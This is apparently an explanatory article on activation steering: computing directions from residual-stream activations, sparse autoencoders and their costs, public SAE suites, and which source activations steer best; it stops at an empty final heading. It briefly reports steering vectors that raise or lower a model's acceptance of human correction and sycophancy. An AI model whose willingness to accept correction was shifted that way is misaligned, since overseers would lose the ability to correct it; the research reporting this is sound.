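# Steering a language model without a sparse autoencoder: computing directions from residual-stream activations

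## Steering, the residual stream and sparse autoencoders

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by editing its internal state while it runs. The person steering adds a vector, a list of numbers, to the values the model has computed partway through, and the model continues from the altered values. The prompt and the weights learned in training do not change. A well-chosen vector can make the text more formal or more cheerful, or turn its subject to weddings.

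The steering vector can come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second neural network that researchers train to split a model's internal state into parts that a person can interpret. Training an SAE is expensive, and many models have none. The alternative is to compute the vector directly from the model's internal values. Researchers run the model on texts that show a behaviour and on texts that lack it, then calculate how the values differ. Both methods depend on how a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, passes information from one stage to the next.

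### One token through a transformer

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) uses the word "cat" as an example. A tokenizer turns the word into an ID number, say 1777, and a lookup table turns the number into a vector, the token's embedding. A stack of layers then transforms this vector. After the last layer, a matrix converts the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. The model picks a next token, perhaps "sleeps", appends it to the text and repeats the process.

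For steering, what matters is how the layers pass the vector along. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other token positions, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Each reads it by matrix multiplication, computes a result and adds that result back. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. At any depth it is simply a sum:

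residual stream after layer l = embedding + output of layer 1 + … + output of layer l

An activation, written h, is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token position. It has d_model entries: 768 in the smallest GPT-2, 1,600 in GPT-2 XL, and up to tens of thousands in large models. A 20-token prompt in a 32-layer model gives 640 activations. Papers number activations differently. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) takes h at the output of a layer, whereas *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) takes it at the input, so the same activation can be labeled 15 in the first paper and 16 in the second.

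In the models that people usually steer, a token cannot attend to later tokens, so its activation can only reflect the text up to its own position. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) illustrates this with the sentences "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The activation at "bar" is the same in both, because the words that show which meaning is intended come later.

The individual entries of h need not mean anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. There is no particular reason, then, to expect entry 412 to track a concept such as formality. If the stream holds a concept in some simple form, a more natural place to look is a direction, which combines many entries in fixed proportions.

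### Adding a vector

The basic intervention is one line:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is a direction, a vector of length one that stands for a concept or behaviour, and α is the steering strength. Their product αv is the steering vector. The next layer reads h′ instead of h. It multiplies what it reads by a weight matrix W, and W(h + αv) = Wh + αWv, so steering adds a constant, αWv, to the result. (This leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before each reading.) The steering vector also stays in the stream for later layers, unless one of them writes something that cancels it.

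Suppose a researcher wants more formal answers. She collects pairs of replies with the same content, one formal ("I would be grateful for a prompt response") and one casual ("get back to me soon"), runs the model on all of them, and records the activations at one layer. She subtracts the average casual activation from the average formal one and scales the result to length one to get v. Then, while the model answers a question about renewing a library card, her code adds αv to the activation h at that layer for each new token, giving h′ = h + αv. This raises the component along v by exactly α, since v·h′ = v·h + α, and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged at that layer. If v captures formality and little else, the answer should explain the same renewal procedure more formally. A negative α should make it more casual, and an α that is too large tends to ruin the text.

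Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) report a similar case in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*. They computed a vector from a set of fantasy stories and added it to Meta's open model Llama 2 7B while it continued a story about a boy kicking a football. Without the vector, the boy came in and announced that he would play professionally, whereas with it he had found a strange creature in the garden, which turned out to be a fairy.

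Many authors multiply the raw difference by the strength without first scaling it to length one. Strengths from different papers are then not directly comparable, and a strength of 2 in one paper may change the activations far more than a strength of 60 in another.

### Concepts as directions

Steering along a direction assumes that moving an activation in a straight line changes the concept and little else. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that neural networks represent many concepts as directions in activation space, and that how far an activation extends along a direction corresponds to how strongly the concept is present. The idea is older than transformers. In the word embeddings of the early 2010s, which gave each word one fixed vector, the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" was roughly the same as the difference between those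 for "man" and "woman". The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" became common much later. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers that used it in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

The strong form of the hypothesis, that every concept is a direction, is almost certainly false. Lee and colleagues collect counterexamples. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, which a single straight line can't represent because Sunday leads back to Monday. Several models place the numbers they use for two-digit addition on a spiral.

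The weak form, on which some concepts are directions, is well supported, with published cases for sentiment, truthfulness, refusal, and latitude and longitude. It has the opposite defect, which is that anyone can dismiss a counterexample by replying that the concept was not among the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim tied to one model, one layer, one concept and one set of test data. Their best illustration is a small transformer that other researchers had trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers for black and white discs, applied to its activations, were only 62 to 75% accurate, while classifiers for "my disc" and "your disc" reached 99%. The activations did represent the board linearly, but in terms that the first classifiers had not tested. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise treats the hypothesis as a family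 of claims.

Lee and colleagues also distinguish between a concept being present in the activations and the model using it. A classifier can find formality at layer 15 even if nothing downstream depends on it, in which case adding the direction will do nothing useful. Only an intervention can show whether the model uses the concept. The main proofs that training favours linear structure apply to the last layer, but experiments tend to find steering most effective in the middle layers, and nobody has fully explained the mismatch. In practice, the hypothesis is a working assumption to be checked for each behaviour. Braun thinks partial linearity is often enough for steering, which seems right, though steering could still fail in many cases.

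The linear picture also motivates the sparse autoencoder. A space with d_model dimensions has room for only d_model directions at right angles to one another, and language models appear to represent far more concepts than that. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model stores concepts along directions that overlap slightly. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) gives a mathematical account in which the number of storable concepts can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if the model has to read them back linearly. The overlap causes interference, so a push along one direction also shifts the activation along nearby directions. It also makes a single activation hard to separate by eye into the many parts that sum to it.

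### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE is an attempt to take the sum apart. It consists of an encoder and a decoder:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The input h is an activation from one layer of the language model. The encoder turns it into z, a vector with many more entries than h, and the function σ sets most of those entries to zero. In the JumpReLU variant, σ sets an entry to zero if it is below that entry's learned threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The decoder uses the few nonzero entries to produce ĥ, its reconstruction of h.

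One unit of z, together with the column of W_dec that belongs to it, is a feature. (Papers on the linear representation hypothesis often use the same word for the concept itself.) If z_j is the value of feature j and d_j is its column, the decoder vector, then

ĥ = b_dec + Σ_j z_j d_j

so the SAE describes every activation as a short sum of vectors drawn from one long, fixed list. Training adjusts the list and the encoder to minimise

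L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₀

The first term is the reconstruction error. In the second, ‖z‖₀ counts the active features, and λ sets the trade-off between reconstruction accuracy and keeping that count low. Training uses no labels, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each feature represents, usually by looking at the texts that activate it. The SAE may not have a feature for the behaviour of interest. The reconstruction is also never perfect, and e = h − ĥ is the part of h that the SAE failed to capture.

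There are two common ways to steer with a feature. The simpler is to add its decoder vector, h′ = h + αd_j. This is the earlier equation with d_j in place of v, so Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, writes a single update rule for both kinds of vector. Once the feature has been chosen, steering needs only that one decoder column, not the rest of the SAE.

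The other way is to fix the feature's value, which the literature calls clamping. Jørgensen and Hansen follow a procedure that Anthropic researchers published in 2024. They encode h, overwrite z_j with a chosen number c, decode the result, and add the leftover e back in. Without that last step the later layers would receive the reconstruction in place of the real activation, and the model would lose everything that the SAE had missed, whether or not it had to do with feature j. Putting e back makes most of the terms cancel:

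h′ = ĥ + (c − z_j)d_j + e = h + (c − z_j)d_j

Fixing a feature's value at c therefore also adds the decoder vector, with a strength that varies from token to token. If c is 10, the method adds 10 times the vector at a token where the feature's value is 0, adds 2 times the vector where the value is 8, and subtracts 2 times the vector where the value is 12. The encoder has to run at every token to compute z_j, the feature's current value. The best-known demonstration used the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. When the researchers raised the feature's value, the model's answers shifted towards the topic of the bridge.

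### How direction-based steering began

The earliest steering vectors were found by search rather than computed from activations. In 2019 Nishant Subramani and co-authors tested whether adding one vector could make a frozen language model reproduce a given sentence word for word. They used LSTMs, the recurrent networks that transformers later replaced, and Subramani (2026) recalls in *Harnessing the Latent Space* that the search for each vector was very slow. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) repeated the experiment on the smallest GPT-2 in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, which introduced the term "steering vector". For each target sentence, they started from a random vector and used gradient descent to raise the sentence's probability. When the vector was added at layer 6 or 7 of 12, the model reproduced nearly every sentence exactly.

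The same paper went from encoding single sentences towards controlling behaviour, using restaurant reviews. It averaged the vectors of 100 positive sentences, subtracted the average for 100 negative ones, and added the difference to the vector of a new sentence. "The desserts were very bland" did not change at a strength of 1.0, but at 1.5 "very bland" became "very tasty". Steering in the negative direction at a strength of 1.5 turned praise for the taste into repetitive text about bitterness.

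Turner and colleagues dropped the optimisation and computed the vector directly from residual-stream activations. They ran the model once on each of two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracted one set of activations from the other. They then multiplied the result by a constant and added it to the activations while the model processed a new prompt. When they added a wedding vector at the best layer of GPT-2 XL, over 90% of completions mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without steering.

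Later in 2023, Zou and colleagues grouped a range of such techniques under the name "representation engineering", with directions for concepts such as honesty and emotion. Braun describes their approach as top-down, in contrast to reverse-engineering a network neuron by neuron.

A direction computed from a single pair of prompts is noisy, since "Love" and "Hate" differ in more than sentiment. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023, often cited as Rimsky et al., 2024), Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues averaged the difference in activations over hundreds of contrast pairs. The two texts in each pair were the same multiple-choice question ending in different answer letters, so they differed by a single token. They added the averaged difference at every position after the user's prompt and tested seven behaviours on Llama 2 Chat. In the 13B model, the average probability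 of the answer that accepts correction by humans rose from 0.57 to 0.83 when they added the vector and fell to 0.45 when they subtracted it. The vector for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, had much less effect. Subtracting it lowered the score from 0.63 to 0.56, but adding it also lowered the score, to 0.60.

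## What a sparse autoencoder costs and which models have one

Training an SAE takes far more compute than finding a direction, and the SAE works only on the language model it was trained on and that model's close relatives. This is the usual reason for doing without one, but it doesn't apply when someone has already published a suitable SAE. Since 2024, that has become fairly common for a few families of open models.

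### The size of one SAE

Take a model whose activations have 3,584 entries, such as Google's Gemma 2 9B or Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. A direction in that model is 3,584 numbers. An SAE needs 3,584 weights in the encoder and another 3,584 in the decoder for every feature:

number of weights = 2 × d_model × width

The width is the number of features. At a width of 16,384 the formula gives about 117 million weights, and at a width of 131,072 it gives about 940 million. The biases add almost nothing. Each SAE covers only one layer, and Gemma 2 9B has 42, so a complete set at the larger width has about 39 billion weights, more than four times as many as the language model.

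The gap in data is even wider. Panickssery and colleagues averaged over hundreds of contrast pairs to compute each direction, and code that computes such an average can discard each activation after adding it to the total. Google DeepMind trained each SAE in its first public collection on 4 to 16 billion tokens (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, *Gemma Scope*, 2024). The activations for 8 billion tokens from one location in one layer of Gemma 2 9B take up about 100 TiB of disk.

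Training a single SAE on that data takes only about a day. For a width of 131,072, Lieberum and colleagues needed 45 milliseconds per batch of 4,096 activations on eight TPUv3 chips, an older generation of Google's AI processors, and eight billion activations make about 1.95 million batches. This estimate excludes the time spent running Gemma to produce the activations, and the disks have to deliver more than 1 GiB per second to keep up. A university group could probably manage it, but it would hardly be worth doing for one experiment on formality.

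### The cost of a suite

The compute and storage figures that people usually quote are for whole suites of SAEs. Google DeepMind's announcement of *Gemma Scope* (2024) reports that producing the suite took about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B and that the stored activations came to about 20 PiB. The accompanying paper puts the compute at more than 20% of that used to train GPT-3, an older model. The suite contains over 400 SAEs with more than 30 million features in total, or over 2,000 SAEs counting versions with different levels of sparsity.

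Someone who only wants to steer needs very little of this. Gemma Scope has SAEs at three places in each layer: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. Researchers tracing a computation through the whole network may want all of them, but steering at layer 20 takes only that layer's residual-stream SAE. Most of the 20 PiB also comes from training so many SAEs on the same data. Lieberum and colleagues estimate that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days is at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them. A researcher training only one SAE can generate activations during training and store almost nothing.

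Google DeepMind's second suite, *Gemma Scope 2*, published in December 2025, covers every size of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It required about 110 petabytes of stored data, nearly five times as much as the first suite, and over 1 trillion trained parameters. These totals include transcoders, which are networks that imitate an MLP block, and models that span several layers, so the SAEs alone required less. Even so, the technical paper, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), acknowledges that comprehensive suites remain resource-intensive compared with steering vectors.

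### Which models are covered

In May 2025, Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Feature Extraction and Steering for Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, gave the lack of SAEs for some models as the reason for their method, which computes directions from activations alone. They acknowledged the suites for Gemma and Llama but named the Qwen series as an example of models with none. They also thought it unlikely that anyone would train an SAE for each layer of every model. The claim about Qwen was a fair description of what most researchers could use, but it was not strictly true. Some months earlier, the user huypn16 had apparently uploaded *sae-Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct-codeforces-8x*, a set of SAEs for several layers of a Qwen coding model, to the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

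A year later it no longer was. The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-Scope*, released SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Together with Llama Scope, which He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, built for Llama 3.1 8B, there are now at least four large public suites:

| Suite | Language models | Layers | Widths | SAEs for fine-tuned versions | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
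| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B, 9B, 27B | all in 2B and 9B, three in 27B | 16K to 1M | three layers of 9B | Lieberum and colleagues |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | all | 32K and 128K | none in the original release | He and colleagues |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | all | 16K and 256K, up to 1M in four layers | every size | McDougall and colleagues |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3 1.7B, 8B, 30B-A3B; Qwen3.5 2B, 9B, 27B, 35B-A3B | all | 32K to 128K | Qwen3.5 27B only | the Qwen Team |

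If a model is on this list, there is little practical reason to skip the SAE. Decode Research, an interpretability group, maintains SAELens, a library that loads a published SAE in a few lines of code.

Older models are the most obvious gap. Qwen-Scope starts with Qwen3, although researchers still use Qwen2.5 a great deal. In *Where Steering Signals Come From* (July 2026), Ye, Ran and colleagues compared several ways of building steering vectors on three models, but left out SAE features for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct because they found no suitable open SAE. A few open SAEs do exist for that model. Neuronpedia hosts one of width 131,072 for layer 11, which accompanies Arditi's *Finding Misaligned Persona Features in Open-Weight Models*. rufimelo's *Sparse Autoencoders for Qwen/Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct* adds three of width 16,384, for the first, middle and last layers, but they were trained on a narrow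 collection of code and may well have no feature for a cheerful tone. Ye and colleagues also searched over layers for the best place to steer, which they could not have done with SAEs for only a few layers.

The newer families have gaps too. Qwen-Scope has SAEs for the 2B and 9B versions of Qwen3.5 but not the 4B. *REINS* (2026), a study of steering models towards refusal, trained its own SAEs for all 32 layers of the 4B base model. The model's activations have 2,560 entries and the SAEs are eight times as wide. By the formula above, that is about 105 million weights per layer and 3.4 billion in all, nearly as many as in the model itself.

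The suites offer little for very large models, since the largest model in the table has 35 billion parameters. He et al. list earlier SAEs for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, with up to 16 million and 34 million features respectively, but those models are proprietary. Outsiders cannot read or edit their activations, so they cannot use direction-based steering on them either. A computed direction has the clearest advantage for large models with public weights and no SAE.

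New models usually have no public SAE at first. Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025 and Gemma Scope 2 nine months later. A laboratory that fine-tunes a model for its own purposes may never get an SAE unless it trains one itself, since nobody else has a reason to, but it can compute a direction the same afternoon. The uneven supply of SAEs may also influence which models people study. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (September 2026) uses Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3 8B, which all date from 2024 and have public SAEs.

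### Using a base model's SAE on a fine-tuned version

Most of the SAEs in the table are for base models, which have only learned to continue text. The models people talk to, and usually want to steer, are instruction-tuned, which means they were trained further to answer requests. If a base model's SAE still works after this further training, many more instruction-tuned models have a usable SAE than the table shows.

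Lieberum and colleagues tested whether SAEs trained on the base Gemma 2 9B also work on the instruction-tuned version. They had the instruction-tuned model write 1,024 responses, then reconstructed its activations with the base model's SAEs and, separately, with SAEs trained on the instruction-tuned model. They replaced the real activations with each reconstruction and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. The base model's SAEs harmed prediction only slightly more than the others did, which agrees with earlier findings by Kissane and colleagues.

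The team also measured how much of the variation in the activations the reconstructions missed, and by this measure the base model's SAEs were only "somewhat faithful". They suggest this may be because fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses features it already had, and adds a few chat-specific ones that hardly affect the next token. If so, those few could be a problem for steering, because people want to change behaviours such as refusing a request or speaking as an assistant, which a base model may barely represent. Neither measure involves steering. A good reconstruction shows that the SAE can still describe the activations, but adding a particular decoder vector may have less effect in the fine-tuned model than in the base model.

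For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues continued training the base model's SAEs on conversations, with prompts from public datasets and replies from Gemma 3. This converged faster than training new SAEs from scratch. It is probably also a sensible method for anyone with a private fine-tuned model and an SAE for its base.

Many researchers take an SAE from one version of a model and see whether it works on another. Ye and colleagues applied Llama Scope, which was trained on the base model, to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Li and colleagues' SAE came from a version of Llama that DeepSeek had tuned for reasoning, and they also used it on Meta's instruction-tuned version.

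None of this extends to a separately trained model. Activations have 4,096 entries in Qwen3-8B and 3,584 in Qwen2.5-7B, so the matrices don't fit. Activations in Llama 3.1 8B also have 4,096 entries, but the orientation of the residual stream is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect a direction that represents Chinese text in one model to represent it in the other.

### Small SAEs and the cost per concept

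Training an SAE does not require resources on the scale of Gemma Scope's, and Hugging Face has many that individuals trained. HuggingAnalist's *Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct Sparse Autoencoders* covers four layers with 24,576 features each and was trained on 100 million tokens. *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B*, for the MLP output of one layer, used about 50 million tokens and 12,208 training steps. At the speed that Lieberum and colleagues report for a much wider SAE, that many steps would take about nine minutes on their eight chips, not counting the time to collect the activations. There are also SAEs for larger models, such as adamkarvonen's *qwen_coder_32b_saes*, a 20 GB collection for a coding model with 32 billion parameters.

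The software is also free. A single command in the training code from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trains an SAE for every second layer of Llama 3 8B on one machine with eight GPUs, using at most 48 GB of memory per GPU.

An SAE can be smaller still if its user wants only one concept from it. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) uses SAEs with just 16 features each to find directions with a more consistent meaning than a plain difference in means. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each SAE has about 115,000 weights, a thousandth as many as the smaller SAE at the start of this section. Sixteen features can't serve as a general dictionary of what the model represents.

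A cheap SAE may not work well. 09Catho's *BrainPatch*, an SAE for one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, warns that in a first test a random direction of the same length changed the model's output more than the chosen feature did. That is one small experiment, but fifty or a hundred million tokens is about a hundredth of what Google used, and a rare concept may hardly occur in that much text.

The better economic argument for SAEs is that one SAE has many uses. A direction for formality doesn't help with sycophancy, so a researcher studying fifty behaviours has to collect fifty sets of contrast pairs, while a single SAE offers tens of thousands of features at once. The Qwen Team also used its SAEs to estimate how far benchmarks overlap, to detect toxic text and to guide further training, so steering alone doesn't have to justify the compute spent on training them.

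How much data an SAE saves depends on how the researcher finds the right feature. The Qwen Team describes two methods. In the contrastive method, she runs texts with and without the behaviour through the SAE and picks the features whose average values differ most. This requires the same kind of data as a difference in means, so the SAE saves no data collection. In the other method, a language model reads the texts that activate each feature and writes a short description, which the researcher can then search. This requires no contrast pairs, provided that the SAE has a feature for the behaviour and that its description is right. The language model first has to write up to 131,072 descriptions per layer, although Neuronpedia publishes them for many SAEs.

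An SAE can also help when nobody knows yet which behaviour to look for. The Qwen Team had a model that sometimes switched to Chinese while answering in English. They ranked the features by how active they were in one such answer, found one for Chinese text near the top, and suppressed it. The answer then stayed in English. The Chinese was easy to see in this case, so contrast pairs of English and Chinese replies would probably have worked too. An SAE would help more with a fault whose cause is not visible in the text.

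## Choosing the activations that a direction is computed from

The researcher computes a direction from averages of the residual-stream activations she records on two sets of texts. If the model was not representing a feature such as formality at the recorded positions, averaging cannot recover it. The direction also includes anything else that differs systematically between the two sets. It therefore depends heavily on which texts she runs, which token positions she records and which layer she records them at. Ye and colleagues compare these choices directly and call the rule that picks or averages token positions the readout.

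### Texts that differ in one respect

Take the researcher who wants more formal answers. Suppose that her formal replies are also longer, as formal replies tend to be. Suppose too that the model represents formality along a direction F and length along a direction L at right angles to it. The casual activations average 1 along F and 1 along L, and the formal ones average 4 along F and 5 along L. The difference is

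(4F + 5L) − (F + L) = 3F + 4L

and scaling it to length one gives v = 0.6F + 0.8L. At a steering strength of 10 she pushes the activation 6 units towards formality and 8 units towards length. The answers come out longer and somewhat more formal, and she may well mistake the padding for formality.

Collecting more pairs of the same kind won't help, because each has the same flaw. Matching the lengths would help, since the difference is then 3F and v is F. She could also make the formal reply longer in half of the pairs and shorter by the same amount in the other half, so that length cancels in the average.

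Multiple-choice pairs need the same kind of balancing. One text ends in "A" and the other in "B", and if "A" always went with the behaviour, the direction would encode the letter as well as the behaviour. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, avoided this by assigning the letters at random for each pair.

The choice of examples matters even when the goal stays the same. Jorgensen and colleagues tried to make GPT-2 Small less toxic, once with "loving" texts written by GPT-3.5 and once with ordinary non-toxic comments. The loving texts reduced toxicity more but also made the output more positive in sentiment. The non-toxic comments reduced toxicity with little change in sentiment, which is preferable if the aim is only to make the model inoffensive.

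Some concepts have no obvious opposite to subtract. A model can refuse a request or comply with it, but the word "bank" has no such natural pair of replies. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) solves this with lists of word-game clues. The lists for "bank" and "treasury" share clues that fit both words, such as "money" and "finance", but each also has clues that fit only its own word, such as "teller" for "bank" and "bonds" for "treasury". The shared clues keep the contrast within finance, so the direction should capture what separates the two words.

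### Four recipes

The multiple-choice pairs of Panickssery and colleagues differ only in the final answer letter. For example, one question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. One version ends with the letter for "yes" and the other with the letter for "no". Since no token can attend to later ones, the activations first differ at the answer letter, and Panickssery and colleagues take them from that position.

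A single answer letter can carry a behaviour such as sycophancy. When Llama 2 7B Chat was allowed to continue after each letter, it typically justified the choice, and after the sycophantic letter it even agreed with opinions that it would normally dispute. This suggests that at the letter the model has already made the choice but has not yet written out the behaviour in words.

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, compare a request with the same request plus an instruction. For example, they pair a request for facts about Lionel Messi with a request for the same facts as JSON. They record the activation at the last token of each prompt, before the model writes anything, and average the differences over many requests. This method holds the request constant and needs no example answers, but the model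 must already be able to follow the instruction when asked. On four models, steering with these vectors raised compliance with formatting instructions from roughly 10% to roughly 30% when the prompt did not mention the format.

Such a vector still contains everything associated with the instruction. Stolfo and colleagues checked which output tokens each vector favours. The JSON vector favoured an opening brace and the word "json", as expected, while the vector for answering in Urdu favoured "Islam" and "Pakistan". They reasonably took this as a sign that the vectors were relevant, but the results also suggest that the Urdu vector contains associations with the language as well as the language itself.

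Jorgensen and colleagues need only a set of target texts. They average the activations over every token position in a collection of fantasy stories, for example, and subtract the average over a sample of general text. A model's activations are not centred on zero, and without the subtraction their large shared offset dominates the vector. At layer 29 of GPT-2 XL, the uncentred vectors for fantasy, science fiction and sports all favoured the same five tokens, including "unthinkable" and "enormous". After centring, the fantasy vector favoured "enchanted" and "magical", and the sports vector favoured "victorious" and "triumph". The method suits a genre, which has no opposite, but it controls for very little else in the texts. If the fantasy stories are also in the past tense or about children, the direction will reflect that too.

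In 2025, Runjin Chen and co-authors published persona vectors for character traits. They compute each vector from activations averaged over the tokens of responses that show the trait. The results of Ye and colleagues suggest that this may not be the best of the four methods, although it looks like the most direct because every recorded position belongs to a text with the desired behaviour.

### Changing only the source

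Ye and colleagues kept the way of steering fixed and varied the source activations. They used the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with 20 targets in four families:

- mentioning an ordinary thing such as a cat, coffee or music (11 targets)
- a persona or style, such as angry, flattering or full of emojis (7 targets)
- refusing to answer
- giving nonsensical or false answers

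For each target, they built vectors from 16 source prompts and tested them on 70 to 100 separate questions that did not mention the target, such as "What supports creativity?" A language model judged whether each answer showed the target and stayed readable, so "Cat cat cat cat" counted as a failure. The judge agreed with independent labels on 87% of 400 sampled outputs.

The source text was a prompt asking for the behaviour, the same prompt with an answer that showed it, or the answer alone. The activations came from either the last token of each text or the average over all its tokens. Five methods turned these activations into vectors: the average of the positive examples, the average difference from negative examples, the first principal component of each (the line along which they vary most), and SAE features, which were not used on Qwen.

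| Source text | Readout | Llama | Qwen | Gemma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | last token | 0.336 | 0.506 | 0.586 | 0.476 |
| Prompt only | mean | 0.164 | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.333 |
| Prompt and answer | last token | 0.060 | 0.210 | 0.473 | 0.248 |
| Prompt and answer | mean | 0.231 | 0.527 | 0.521 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | last token | 0.078 | 0.241 | 0.330 | 0.216 |
| Answer only | mean | 0.119 | 0.193 | 0.281 | 0.198 |

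Vectors computed from the activation at the prompt's last token had a success rate of 0.476 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.198 for vectors computed from activations averaged over the answer alone. The prompt gave better results even though it contains no example of the behaviour and the answer consists almost entirely of it. Both rates are averaged over the four families and the ways of building the vector.

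The absolute scores are probably too high, because the team searched a grid of source layers, intervention layers and steering strengths and picked the best setting on the same questions that they used for the score. When they repeated the main comparison over five random splits, with separate questions for choosing the settings, directions from the prompt's last token still scored higher than directions from the averaged answers, by 0.198 on Llama, 0.287 on Qwen and 0.281 on Gemma. Choosing settings on the scored questions therefore does not explain the gap.

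The lead of the prompt's last token over an average of the prompt and answer together is less secure. The average scores higher on Qwen, and also on Gemma when the vector is a plain difference in means (0.786 against 0.767). In that same Gemma setting, averaging the answer alone scores only 0.324, so the clearest lesson for someone using difference in means is to keep the prompt.

### Before and after the behaviour

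Ye and colleagues explain the results by whether the activation comes before or after the behaviour. At the last token of the prompt, the model has read the instruction and is about to act on it, which they call an execution-boundary state. An activation recorded after the behaviour has appeared reflects the text already written. A classifier can detect the behaviour from that activation, but the activation may do little to make the model repeat it.

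The test of this idea used prompts that end just before the target word. For "dog", the user asks what makes mornings easier and the assistant's reply breaks off at "Mornings feel easier when I see my". An instruction to write about dogs, three finished examples, or both came before this unfinished exchange. The activations always came from the last token. Prompts with both the instruction and the examples were the best source on every model, scoring 0.389 on Llama, 0.640 on Qwen and 0.625 on Gemma. The instruction alone came close on Llama and Gemma.

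Examples without an instruction scored only 0.160, 0.201 and 0.281 on the same three models, hardly better than averaged answers on Qwen and no better on Gemma. The theory doesn't easily explain this, since a reply that breaks off before "dog" after three replies about dogs looks like an execution boundary. The paper suggests that examples alone may not reliably produce the intended state. That may be true, but it is still unclear whether the better scores come mainly from the position or from the explicit instruction.

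They also used 16 tasks with a short, definite answer, such as giving a word's opposite or a country's capital. In these tasks the behaviour ends once the answer appears, whereas an angry reply stays angry for several sentences. Directions computed from states before the answer steered far better than those computed from texts containing the answer, and this time examples alone worked well too. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the two sources differed in text, position and readout. The source before the answer included an instruction, examples or both, while the source with the answer was a bare pair such as "big" and "small", averaged over its tokens.

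The same account could explain why averaging activations over a prompt and its answer often works. In the middle of an angry reply, the model is also about to write the next angry words, so some of the averaged positions are boundary states. Ye and colleagues removed the component along a boundary direction from the averaged vectors. For prompts with answers, success fell from 0.521 to 0.305 on Gemma, from 0.231 to 0.149 on Llama and from 0.527 to 0.334 on Qwen. The component clearly matters, but the boundary direction steers well, so removing it from any working vector would probably hurt, and over half of the success rate remained in each case.

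Some of their detailed results also favour reading activations after the behaviour. With difference in means on Gemma, the best source for mentioning a cat or coffee was the last token after a prompt and its answer, which scored 0.847, against 0.709 for the prompt alone. For refusal, the best source was the last token of an answer alone, at 0.625 against 0.537. Reading before the behaviour therefore seems a good default, but it isn't always best.

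Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, computed a direction from Llama 3.3 70B's activations before the model began to answer. Adding it raised the rate of one kind of response from 0% to 86%, while a random direction of the same length had no effect. This shows that activations from before generation can be enough to compute an effective direction, but not that they are better than later ones. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) also takes activations from its contrast pairs just before the answer rather than at the answer letter.

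Braun found that the position mattered much less. He built vectors for 36 multiple-choice datasets on Llama 2 7B Chat from seven types of prompt, with different combinations of an instruction, five examples and an answer already filled in. He took activations from the answer token when the answer was filled in, and from the last token of the prompt otherwise. The resulting vectors pointed in distinctly different directions but steered about equally well overall, and a dataset that responded to vectors from one prompt type tended to respond to vectors from the others. This may be consistent with Ye and colleagues' results, because in a multiple-choice question the model reaches the answer letter before it has written any explanation, so both positions come before most of the behaviour. Braun also measured only the scores of the two answer tokens, which is a narrower test than whether the model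 can write a readable paragraph about dogs.

The persona-vector work conflicts more directly. Ye and colleagues report that Chen and co-authors also examined the effect of the source text, for a small set of persona traits, and reached a different conclusion. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of behaviour. For personas and styles on Gemma, again with difference in means, Ye and colleagues got 0.969 by averaging over prompts and answers together and 0.934 from the prompt's last token. Averaging over a response therefore seems reasonable for a persona but risky for a refusal or a mention of coffee. Ye and colleagues also did not test averaging over the answer's tokens alone while keeping the prompt in context, which is the obvious way to read a response that the model has just written. The conflict will remain open until someone tests that on all four families.

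### Tail subtraction

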